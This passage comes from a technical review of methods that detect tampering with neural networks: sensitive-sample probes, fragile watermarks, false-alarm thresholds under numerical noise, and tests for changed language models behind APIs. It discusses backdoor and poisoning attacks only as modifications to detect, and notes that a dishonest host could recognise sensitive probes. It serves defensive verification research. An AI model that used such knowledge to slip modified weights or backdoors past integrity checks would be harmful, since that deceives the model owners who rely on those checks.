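Wang and colleagues tested these probes against three kinds of backdoor and against pruning, which removes the least important weights. They detected every modification with five probes. With one probe, they detected pruning only 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, but more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They attribute the difference to the more complicated boundary of a network with more classes. On CIFAR-10, a second probe raised detection to 98%, well above the 82% expected if the probes were independent. This may be because the probes lie on both sides of the boundary, so a shift that doesn't change one probe's label can change the other's.

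Bai and colleagues see little advantage in building probes without access to the weights, because the owner already has them. They also warn that someone who builds probes by querying an already altered network will record that network's labels, so the altered network will pass the test.

MiSentry, which all five IBSF researchers helped to develop, also dates from 2024. The owner makes modified copies of the original network and, without looking for the boundary, searches for images on which the copies' outputs differ most from the original's. TamperNN's weight jittering used a modified copy in a similar way, but only to select from existing images. Ecosyste.ms' *BIV Benchmark*, an index entry for the MiSentry team's public code, lists the modifications that the code can produce, including fine-tuning all layers or only the last ones, pruning, quantisation and several kinds of poisoning.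 MiSentry relies on the simulated copies resembling what somebody will actually do to the network.

### Single-probe results on ImageNet

In 2025 Bai and colleagues measured how often a single probe detected various modifications to an ImageNet classifier. Fine-tuning the last layer with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was the hardest modification to detect for every method. The learning rate scales each update to the weights, so a low rate changes them less. Sensitive samples detected this fine-tuning 35.4% of the time, PublicCheck 42.5% and MiSentry 84.9%. The table gives the results for IBSF and SDBF, in percent, next to the flip rate from the exact-tie argument.

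| K | 1 − 1/K | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 83.2 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 87.5 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 91.4 |

For 99% confidence, an owner would need 11 sensitive samples but only 2 SDBF probes with K = 10, assuming the probes flip independently.

IBSF stays surprisingly close to the simple formula, within about six percentage points at every K and within 1.3 points at K = 8 and K = 10. SDBF is above the formula at every K, which could not happen if only the K chosen classes could be predicted and the shifts were exchangeable. This is probably because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a large enough shift can make a class outside the chosen K the top prediction.

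The results for larger modifications support this. At K = 2, the formula gives 50%, but a single IBSF probe detected a backdoor 84.9% of the time and a single SDBF probe 88.7%. By the formula, 88.7% corresponds to a tie among about nine classes. Backdoor training may also break the assumption of exchangeable shifts, because it pushes the network towards the attacker's chosen class. Increasing K therefore matters most for gentle modifications. For quantisation, IBSF's detection rate rose only from 90.4% at K = 2 to 91.3% at K = 10.

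The next table compares the methods on several modifications, again using one probe, with results in percent. Unlearning removes the influence of some training data from a network, and online learning continues training the network on new data.

| Modification | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF, K = 10 | SDBF, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 35.4 | 42.5 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
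| Unlearning | 43.1 | 59.4 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
| Online learning | 56.8 | 55.9 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Backdoor | 67.1 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| Pruning | 72.2 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Quantisation | 81.2 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| Network with a different architecture | 82.6 | 84.5 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 96.1 |

SDBF has the highest rate in every row, but its lead over MiSentry and IBSF is small. The methods differ most on the three kinds of further training in the top rows. Bai and colleagues also tried flipping bits in the stored weights, which damaged the network so badly that it could no longer classify properly. Even the sensitive-samples method detected this 91.2% of the time, and a larger K did not consistently improve detection.

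The last row shows that SDBF probes are poor at revealing where a suspect network came from. A network with a different architecture flipped 96.1% of the probes, and a copy with a gently fine-tuned last layer flipped 91.4%. Out of 100 probes, the owner would expect about 4 matches from the different network and 9 from the copy, which is too close to tell the two apart reliably. With sensitive samples, the expected numbers are 17 and 65. Researchers have since adapted points where several classes meet to support ownership claims.

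### Very small changes and adversarially trained networks

In their 2024 experiments with IBSF, Bai and colleagues also tested a modification even narrower than ordinary last-layer fine-tuning. They gave one training image a wrong label and fine-tuned only the last layer until the network predicted that label. On CIFAR-10, one IBSF probe detected this change 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. Both figures are well below the formula's 50% and 90%, as expected if the change often moved the scores by less than the remaining margin.

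Five probes at K = 10 still detected the change in every trial. With a detection rate of 65.2% per probe, five independent probes would be expected to detect it in 99.5% of trials. Bai and colleagues made ten altered networks for each kind of modification and drew probes 100 times for each network, so the detection rate is based on 1,000 trials but only ten examples of the attack.

In one case, with K = 2 and a single probe, sensitive samples detected a trojan slightly more often than IBSF, by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on traffic signs. Trojan training changes the last layer heavily, and the sensitive-sample search targets that layer's weights. At K = 10, IBSF was ahead by 16.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.5 on traffic signs.

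Adversarial training could also affect how well these probes work. Training a network on adversarial images tends to smooth the boundary between classes, and SDBF looks for steep boundaries. Bai and colleagues therefore tested SDBF on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies of 92.4% and 93.3% on ordinary images. They again fine-tuned only the last layer at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

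At K = 2, detection with one probe fell slightly and the probes took a little longer to make. SDBF remained effective with larger K. Bai and colleagues suggest that adversarial training smooths the boundary between an image's true class and the class an attacker aims for, but does nothing specific to the places where three or more classes meet. They present this as an intuition and leave the detailed mechanism to later work.

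### Lower flip rates in 2026

The newer methods also performed much worse on the nine networks that Hoque and colleagues used to re-test sensitive samples. Averaged over 270 modified models, the flip rate was 49% for SDBF, 46% for IBSF, 29% for PublicCheck, 21% for MiSentry and 13% for sensitive samples, compared with 7% for ordinary images. The table breaks down the rates for the four newer methods, in percent.

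| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 21.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Making one chosen image change class | 19.0 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network | 79.4 | 76.3 | 49.8 | 38.7 |
| Flipping up to five bits in the stored weights | 48.0 | 47.2 | 25.7 | 10.0 |
| Storing weights in 4 to 8 bits | 66.4 | 61.0 | 51.7 | 43.0 |
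| Setting the smallest weights to zero | 62.0 | 61.4 | 40.8 | 28.1 |

SDBF, IBSF, PublicCheck and sensitive samples rank in the same order as in most of the 2025 ImageNet tests, but their detection rates are lower. For last-layer fine-tuning, SDBF's rate fell from 91.4% to 21.4% and IBSF's from 88.7% to 15.5%. Both teams used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but Hoque and colleagues stopped so early that their fine-tuning may have changed the weights much less. For backdoors, they kept training until the attack worked, aiming for a 90% success rate. The gap there is far smaller, with SDBF detecting 79.4% against 93.3% in the earlier test. This pattern is consistent with the probes having a small remaining margin, which a backdoor easily overcomes but very gentle fine-tuning often does not.

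The remaining margin may have been larger in the 2026 experiments for two reasons. Hoque and colleagues rounded each probe to 8-bit pixel values, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. A gradient search produces fractional values, so rounding moves the image slightly away from the tie between classes. The published update rule for IBSF has no rounding step. Hoque and colleagues also limited how far an image could move from its source, and a tight limit can stop the search before K classes tie.

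In the IBSF experiments, the bit-flipping attack reversed the most damaging bit, whereas Hoque and colleagues preferred flips that changed the fewest predictions, making the attack much harder to notice.

They also wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry, which could differ from the originals in ways that reduce the flip rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because IBSF's rates fell too, even though they ran its official code. Using a rewritten version may matter more for MiSentry, which detected last-layer fine-tuning twice as often as PublicCheck in the 2025 test but only a fifth as often in the 2026 one. Hoque and colleagues gave it 12 modified copies of each network to learn from. If those copies did not include changes as slight as last-layer fine-tuning, MiSentry would have been unlikely to find images that reveal it.

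The two teams also used different mixtures of networks and datasets. With so many differences, we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributed.

Even at the lower flip rates, SDBF needs far fewer probes than ordinary images do. At a flip rate of 21.4%, 20 probes are enough to detect gentle fine-tuning with 99% confidence, compared with roughly 1,900 ordinary images for the same fine-tuning. An owner should allow for more than 20, because 21.4% is an average. Hoque and colleagues also found that more sensitive probes are easier for a dishonest host to recognise.

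Moving probes closer to an exact tie would raise both the flip rate and the risk of false alarms. If the tiny numerical differences between machines are exchangeable, they flip an exactly tied label with the same probability as fine-tuning does, 1 − 1/K, even when nobody has modified the network. The owner therefore needs probes whose margin is larger than these differences but smaller than the shift caused by the smallest modification worth detecting.

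## Trigger images made to change class after fine-tuning (fragile watermarks)

An owner can train a network so that its predicted classes for a secret set of images change easily, rather than search for images where they already do. Researchers call these secret images triggers, and the set a fragile watermark. Its labels are meant to change when anybody retrains the network. An ordinary watermark, also called robust, can use secret images too, but its labels are meant to survive retraining because they help prove ownership of a stolen copy.

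The term "fragile watermark" has since widened. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) also applies it to sensitive samples, and separates methods that alter the network from methods that only search for suitable inputs.

### Training the triggers into the network

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, start from a network that the owner has already trained.

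1. Generate pseudo-random images from a secret key. If there are C classes, image number i gets the label i mod C, so the labels run through the classes in turn and have nothing to do with the pictures.
2. Fine-tune the network on the triggers together with a random tenth of the original training images. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the network gives to the assigned class.
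3. Fine-tune on the triggers alone with the loss −log p_t + α Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the probabilities of all the classes.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the network gives every trigger its assigned label and its accuracy on held-out images reaches a level the owner has set.

In step 3, the cross-entropy term is lowest when the assigned class has all the probability, while the variance term is lowest when every class has the same share. Minimising both together puts the assigned class only slightly ahead of the rest, so the margin is small. Without step 3, the same images and labels form a robust watermark, which Zhu and colleagues used for comparison.

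The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet-50 on Caltech101, a set of pictures in 101 classes. The watermarked networks were then fine-tuned on five kinds of data: the original training images, new images of the same kind, and three poisoned sets. For CIFAR-10, each poisoned set contained only 75 poisoned images, equal to 0.15% of the training set. Trigger images changed class under all five kinds of data, and fastest under the poisoned sets. When only the last layer of ResNet-50 was fine-tuned, the share of trigger images that kept their labels fluctuated wildly from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next.

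Zhu and colleagues also count how many triggers the model puts in each class. The assigned labels are spread evenly, so uneven counts reveal a modification. The counts became much more uneven after poisoning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Counting can miss a change that checking each label would find, because if two triggers swap classes, both labels are wrong but the counts stay the same.

### What altering the network costs

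Zhu and colleagues report that embedding the triggers reduced accuracy by less than 0.3%, and sometimes raised it slightly. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, found a larger drop in accuracy, from 91.2% to 90.3%, when they applied the method to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That is about 90 more errors on the 10,000 test images. The owner chooses the accuracy at which embedding may stop, so different settings could explain part of the gap between the two results.

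Methods that only choose inputs avoid this drawback and also work for a network already in service. With Zhu's method, the owner has to embed the triggers before handing the network over and check them again after every legitimate update. Altering the network might still be worthwhile if it made the triggers more sensitive, but Yin and colleagues compared only the two methods' accuracy, not their flip rates.

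Marks written directly into the weights raise a similar problem. Lyu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Difference Contraction Watermarking for Static Deep Neural Networks*, describe the damage from irreversible embedding as permanent. Reading such a mark requires access to the weights, and an owner with that access can compare hashes instead.

### Generating triggers for a network that stays as it is

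Yin and colleagues keep Zhu's loss but apply it to the images. They train a generator, a second network that turns 512 random numbers into an image. The classifier returns class probabilities for that image, and training adjusts the generator to lower −log p_t + a Var(p). After 300 epochs, the generator produces 100 triggers.

The weight a determines how far ahead the assigned class stays. Suppose that six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes share the probability, with the assigned class at p and the other five equal. The loss is then lowest where

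a(0.24p² − 0.04p) = 1,

or at p = 1 if the solution is larger than 1. For a = 200, this gives 25% for the assigned class and 15% for each of the others. One trigger that Yin and colleagues made with a = 200 had 24.5% on the leading class and between 14.6% and 14.9% on five others, so the formula describes it well.

The next table compares these calculated probabilities with the share of triggers that changed label when Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of ResNet-18. The measured shares are averages over 60 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The calculated probabilities are only a guide because the number of tied classes may vary with a.

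| a | Assigned class, calculated | Each of five rivals, calculated | Triggers that changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| 200 | 25% | 15% | 57% |
| 400 | 22% | 16% | 66% |
| 800 | 19% | 16% | 74% |

At a = 1, the variance term is too weak to make the model's prediction on the image uncertain, and the triggers did not detect the fine-tuning at all. The larger networks tested, up to ResNet-152, gave similar results.

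For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they raised a to 4,000. On average, 32% of the 100 triggers changed class, but only 3 did in the epoch most favourable to an attacker. In that epoch, an owner who sent all 100 would still have noticed the modification, but one who sent ten at random would have missed it 73% of the time.

### Turning ordinary images into triggers

The generated triggers look like noise, which a dishonest host could filter out. An overlapping team therefore started from training images in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*. For a network with n classes, they compute

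D(p) = Σ_i p_i (p_i − 1/n)²,

which is zero when all the classes tie. They then move every pixel by a tiny step in the direction that lowers D, and repeat this up to 10,000 times. (The printed update adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise D. It has to be subtracted.) The trigger's label is whichever class ends up on top.

"Decision-based" normally describes a method that uses only predicted labels, but here only the final check is limited to labels. The search needs all the class probabilities and also how D responds to each pixel. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so estimating that response from queries alone would take over 12,000 queries per step, or more than 120 million over the 10,000 steps for one trigger. The search took 160 seconds on a home graphics card, so the team almost certainly computed the gradients inside the network. In a journal paper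 on the approach in *FTG*, the same group (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls it "score-based" instead, and the 2024 survey lists it among the methods that need the network's internals to make triggers.

The team tested the triggers by fine-tuning four networks on ordinary training images, for 100 epochs in the main run. The table shows the average percentage of trigger images that changed label. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

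| Dataset and network | Ordinary images, rate 10⁻⁵ | 2022 triggers, rate 10⁻⁵ | 2023 triggers, rate 10⁻⁵ | 2023 triggers, rate 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 38 | 74 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.21 | 21 | 75 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 4.91 | 19 | 83 | 89 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | 2.90 | 12 | 50 | 53 |

Dividing the learning rate by 100 lowered the flip rate of the 2023 triggers by only three to six percentage points. This fits the exact-tie argument, since the size of the shift doesn't matter at an exact tie. The 2023 loss lacks the term in the 2022 loss that keeps the assigned class ahead, so its triggers can come closer to a tie. This makes them more sensitive to fine-tuning and to anything else that disturbs the scores.

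The team also added random noise to all the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 changed the predicted class of 82% of the 2023 triggers on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on TinyImageNet. It changed the class of at most 5% of the 2022 triggers on any of the three datasets.

### Pairs of images on either side of a boundary

A single trigger misses any modification that moves the boundary away from it, so K and M worked better as a pair in the toy classifier. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs deliberately.

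They first add a layer that reduces the network's class scores to two, with weights generated from a secret key that belongs to one customer. Two scores are easier to equalise than a hundred. Starting from random pixels, they search for an image on which the scores are nearly equal and also large, the same combination that SDBF used a year later. Then they push the image towards the boundary with

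x ← x + η sign(∇_x J),

where J is the network's loss for the current label and η is the size of the step. As soon as the label changes, they keep the images from just before and just after the crossing. With η = 10⁻⁶ and pixel values between 0 and 1, the two images are almost identical.

The extra layer takes the class scores as input, so the owner needs a service that returns those scores, not just the predicted label, or a host willing to run the layer.

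Gao and colleagues made 150 pairs for each of three networks and compared these with random pairs of the 2023 triggers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which at least one label changed, with the figure for the 2023 triggers in brackets. To add the backdoor, they trained the network on ten marked images along with normal ones, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, until it had learned all ten.

| Modification | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 | Flowers in 102 classes, ResNet-152 |
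|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.6 (86.1) | 92.6 (73.7) | 99.2 (47.6) |
| Fine-tuning, rate 10⁻⁵ | 100 (51.7) | 97.6 (76.0) | 100.0 (33.6) |
| Fine-tuning, rate 10⁻⁸ | 99.6 (49.5) | 51.4 (71.8) | 91.8 (17.1) |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 44.7 (54.7) | 79.3 (82.0) | 49.3 (64.0) |

The pairs were much better than the older triggers at detecting backdoors and most of the fine-tuning. They did worse on traffic signs at the lowest rate, perhaps because Gao and colleagues used a step of 10⁻⁴ for VGG-16, which leaves a gap 100 times wider between the two images. They also did worse on all three networks when the weights were reduced from 32 bits to 8. Gao and colleagues suggest that two triggers from unrelated places give more independent chances of detection than two neighbouring ones.

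The comparison may understate how well the 2023 method works. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, its single triggers changed class 31% of the time, compared with 75% in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used a different ResNet and moved the pixels in steps of 10⁻⁵. Gao and colleagues used steps of 10⁻³, which are coarse enough that they could easily stop short of a tie between classes.

### How mild the fine-tuning was

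The share of ordinary images that change label roughly measures how hard a modification is to detect. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning at even the lowest learning rate changed the labels of between 1.2% and 4.9% of ordinary images on the three colour datasets. An owner could have detected this with 99% confidence by sending between 92 and 379 ordinary images. The triggers cut that number to between 3 and 7, but these modifications weren't very subtle. The gentlest last-layer fine-tuning that Hoque and colleagues used in 2026 changed the labels of only 0.24% of ordinary images.

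Only 0.06% of ordinary MNIST images changed class after fine-tuning. The figure may be low as much because the task is easy as because the fine-tuning was gentle, since a network that classifies 99.7% of the digits correctly has few test images near a class boundary. MNIST may therefore be a less difficult test than the figure suggests.

Yin and colleagues' 2022 test also used substantial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned for up to 60 epochs on training images mixed with backdoor images, and first checked the model after one full epoch. One epoch on CIFAR-10 covers 50,000 images, and somebody making a small, targeted change could stop long before that.

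At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues used learning rates as low as 10⁻¹⁰. At that rate, none of the ordinary images changed label, but 50% of the pairs did on CIFAR-10 and 68% on the flowers. These results are hard to accept as reported. If the networks used the usual 32-bit numbers, a weight near 0.01 can only change in steps of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. An update of 10⁻¹⁰ times a gradient of ordinary size would be lost to rounding, so most weights of that size would not have changed.

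Batch normalisation may have changed the labels. Both ResNets contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages computed from their inputs. Training normally updates these averages whatever the learning rate, so the network could have changed even with its weights fixed. A more worrying possibility is that the trigger images were so close to a boundary between classes that their labels changed between two runs of the same network.

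### Missing tests for false alarms

An owner could check this by sending the triggers to an untouched copy of the network, preferably on a different machine, and counting the labels that change. Neither of Yin's two papers reports such a test, and neither does Gao's. Zhu's procedure does at least check that the network gives every trigger its assigned label before the embedding ends. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) requires, as part of its definition of a fragile watermark, that the owner can read the mark reliably before any attack.

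Gao's traffic-sign results make the omission more worrying. Single 2023 triggers changed class between 47.3% and 48.0% of the time at every learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. Triggers exactly tied between two classes would change about 50% of the time at any learning rate, but so would triggers that change class at random on every run. The noise experiment on TinyImageNet is some evidence against random changes, at least for that network. Only 22% of the triggers changed under the weakest noise, so spontaneous changes there were probably no more common than that.

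Saving triggers as image files is a more practical source of false alarms. Rounding to 8-bit values can move each pixel by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 2,000 times the gap between the two images of a ResNet pair. Both images would probably end up on the same side of the boundary, so one of the two recorded labels would be wrong on the original network. Rounding would also undo much of the change made to the 2023 triggers on TinyImageNet, which is typically less than half a brightness level per pixel. An owner should therefore round the triggers before recording their labels, as long as the rounded images are still sensitive enough to be useful.

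### Later variants

In *Black Box Watermarking for DNN Model Integrity Detection Using Label Loss*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep Zhu's alternating training but also optimise the trigger images, using a new loss. They want the same triggers to reveal fine-tuning and establish copyright. These aims conflict if fine-tuning changes the label of every trigger, because a claim of ownership needs labels that stay the same.

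In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues make triggers that should keep their labels after harmless changes such as pruning or quantisation, but lose them when somebody plants a backdoor. One part of their loss moves a trigger towards a decision boundary, and another keeps its raw scores close to those of a natural image. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that the two parts are hard to balance, because the right margin depends on which changes the owner wants to tolerate.

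Song and colleagues still alter the classifier beforehand, whereas SDBF, the strongest of the 2025 methods described earlier, only chooses inputs. *Michscan* (2025) warns that test inputs near a boundary may leak key details of the model to recipients, and checks a network by measuring its hardware's power consumption. The survey's call for a common benchmark also applies to all the results above, since each team chose its own networks, triggers and fine-tuning.

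Most fragile watermarks are for image classifiers, but Robinette and colleagues extend the idea to networks that output a whole image. They train the network to output a chosen pattern whenever it receives a trigger, and modifying the network should distort that pattern. Because there is no class label to compare, the owner has to decide how closely the output must resemble the pattern to count as intact.

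## Testing language models that answer differently each time (ESF and RESF)

In TamperNN, Le Merrer and Trédan raise the alarm as soon as one answer changes. This avoids false alarms only if the original network always gives the same answer to the same input. On a real computer, an unmodified network can occasionally change its answer, and a language model that samples its words at random does so often.

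### How an unmodified classifier can change its answer

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from 1, each step gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A network's scores are sums of many products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The same weights and the same input can therefore give slightly different scores.

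In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) used this effect to identify processors. They moved images towards a decision boundary until one type of processor gave a different label from the other three. An AMD processor labelled one picture a shirt with 50.00011% confidence, while an older Intel processor labelled it a coat with 49.99996%. Each type gave the same label every time. They aimed for a gap of less than a millionth between the top two probabilities, and the full search succeeded for only 70.5% of their clothing pictures and 28.25% of their CIFAR-10 images. Few probes would be this close to a boundary by accident. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) found that the order of addition can move the boundary of a simple classifier, but can't change the labels of inputs far enough from it.

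The number format affects the predicted class more than the processor does. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran four image classifiers on 7,854 images and counted how often the predicted class differed from that of the 32-bit original.

| Change in how the network runs | Images that changed class |
|---|---|
| Different batch size, fewer threads or a GPU, in 32 bits | 0 |
| TF32, a faster and less precise way to multiply 32-bit numbers | up to 0.11% |
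| 16-bit numbers | up to 0.33% |
| 8-bit numbers, where accuracy stayed about the same | 2.4% to 4.1% |

One of the converters uses TF32 by default, so a host could change a few labels unintentionally. Converting to 8 bits is a larger change. An owner who forbids compression will want probes that detect it, while an owner who allows it will want probes whose labels stay the same after compression.

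Rane also picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a pool of 2,000. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 flipped 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. None of the small-margin images flipped under the 27 exact 32-bit conversions. So ordinary images with small margins can reveal a real change without flipping because of 32-bit rounding. Probes that an optimiser has pushed much closer to a tie may be more likely to flip from rounding alone.

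The same image file can be decoded into different pixel values before it reaches the network, which can change the prediction. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test of one classifier on five phones with the same JPEG files. The predictions differed on 0.64% of the images because two of the phones decoded the files into different pixel values. With PNG files, which store the pixels exactly, no predictions differed. Compressing photos at three different JPEG qualities made the predictions differ on 7.6% of them. *SysNoise* (2023) traces such differences to shortcuts in how image libraries decode images, resize them and convert colours. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that decoding and resizing alone can change ResNet-50's accuracy by 1% to 5%. An owner can avoid most of these differences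 by sending PNG files at the size the network expects.

### Choosing a margin above the noise

An owner can measure the numerical noise before choosing probes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and checked whether the model's highest-scoring next word changed. With 16-bit numbers, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. The top two scores were less than 0.05 apart at all 62, although only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changes are also rare in larger models and occur at near-ties.

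Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recommend a margin of 2Q, where Q is a change in the gap between the two highest scores that only one position in a thousand exceeds. They double Q because the leading score might fall by Q while the runner-up rises by Q, but the gap already includes both movements, so the doubling is an extra allowance. The recommended margin is about 0.0001 in 32-bit numbers, 0.09 in the usual 16-bit format and 0.75 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits. An owner who calibrates in 32 bits would therefore choose a margin thousands of times too small for a host that uses bfloat16.

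The owner also has to measure under the host's real conditions. With texts of 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), a batch of 8 changed more than half of the gaps in bfloat16 and a batch of 32 changed none.

The margin must also be smaller than the shift that fine-tuning causes, which the owner can estimate by lightly fine-tuning a few copies. Suppose noise shifts the gap between the top two scores by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A margin of 2.33σ then leaves a 1% chance that noise flips the label. If the shift from fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 1.6σ, it flips about 7% of such probes. If the shift is many times larger than the noise, the flip rate approaches 50%. A well-chosen margin therefore doesn't help much in detecting modifications whose effect is barely larger than the noise.

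### How many flips should raise the alarm

With some noise remaining, the owner can wait for more than one flip before raising the alarm. If each of s independent probes flips with probability p, the chance of at least r flips is

1 − Σ_{j<r} C(s, j) p^j (1 − p)^(s−j),

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j probes out of s. The table gives this chance for 20 probes, using the three flip rates from the example above.

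| Flips needed for an alarm | Unmodified, p = 0.01 | Gentle fine-tuning, p = 0.07 | Stronger fine-tuning, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 76.6% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 41.3% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.1% | 99.98% |

An owner who raises the alarm at a single flip will wrongly accuse the host in nearly one test out of five. Waiting for three flips almost eliminates false alarms without reducing detection of the stronger fine-tuning, but it misses the gentle fine-tuning five times out of six. Using more probes reduces both false alarms and misses. With 100 probes and an alarm at five flips, the false-alarm rate is 0.3% and the owner catches the gentle fine-tuning 84% of the time.

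These false-alarm rates are too low if noise flips several probes together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical noise statistics at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests the software switches between a few fixed orders of addition. One switch could flip many probes at once. If a software update has a 1% chance of flipping five of the 20 probes together, the three-flip rule has a false-alarm rate of at least 1%, ten times the figure in the table. Resending the probes to the same set-up would only repeat the same flips.

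### From labels to distributions

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a raw score z_i for every token in its vocabulary and then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, like a classifier with a very large number of classes. At higher temperatures it varies its choice. Services often limit the choice to the K most probable tokens (top-K sampling) or to the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share (top-P sampling).

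Even at temperature zero, a small numerical difference that changes one token can alter the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports answers that differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens when only the hardware or batch size changed. At ordinary temperatures, comparing single answers with recorded ones is unreliable. If the original produces its most likely token 90% of the time on each of five prompts, at least one answer will differ from the most likely one in 41% of tests. The owner therefore has to check whether the suspect's answers could have come from the original's probability distribution.

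*Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this by collecting answers from both models and measuring whether answers from different models differ more than answers from the same model. For single-token answers, the distance it uses between two distributions p and q is Σ(p_i − q_i)². Suppose fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% and 50% to 60% and 40%. The true distance is 0.02. But if the owner estimates both distributions from ten answers each, two identical 50–50 models will on average appear 0.1 apart, which hides the difference. The test therefore needs many answers, or prompts on which the distributions differ more.

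*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the method to quantised versions of smaller models. The method detected fewer than 20% of them, and usually about 5%, which was also the false-alarm rate the testers had set. *DiFR* (2025) describes another approach, which finds the rank of the suspect model's token within the original model's probability distribution. If the two models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly.

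### ESF: checking for tokens outside a recorded list

*ESF* (Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting; Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) optimises the prompts so that the test needs fewer answers. This optimisation uses the original model's weights, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate test for people who can only send prompts.

For each prompt, the owner records the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to produce first. The owner later sends the same prompts to the suspect model and flags it as changed if the first token of any response is not on that prompt's list. If the host samples from the top 50 tokens or fewer, the original model can't produce an unlisted token unless numerical noise changes which tokens are in the top 50.

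Bai and colleagues find sensitive prompts by maximising the length of h, the output of the last hidden layer. This is the sensitive-sample objective without softmax, so it ignores the margin. When one token's margin over a single rival grows from 10 to 12, its probability rises only from 99.995% to 99.999%. Bai and colleagues derive a minimum expected change in the token probabilities, but they assume that softmax's response never falls below a constant, which fails when the margin is large.

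The false-alarm results suggest why the prompts still detect changes. When Bai and colleagues let the unmodified Qwen2.5-0.5B sample from its top 100 tokens, 11.2% of its answers were not among the recorded 50. The model must have spread its probability over many tokens, as an image classifier does where many classes meet. A small change in the weights can then easily change which tokens are most likely. The objective doesn't require such flat distributions, but the optimised prompts are gibberish, so the model may not strongly favour any continuation.

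To choose prompts that complement each other, the owner picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose h is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. In one test on a model with a backdoor in its last three layers, choosing two prompts this way raised detection from 61.6% to 88.2%.

### RESF: looking for steep changes in a confident answer

An overlapping team tried to avoid flat distributions. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original's distribution p and the modified model's distribution q:

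D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The divergence measures how strongly, on average, an answer from the original model favours that model over the modified one. Suppose the original picks between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and fine-tuning changes these to 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.116, so it takes about 40 answers from the original to favour it by 100 to 1. A prompt with ten times the divergence would take about four.

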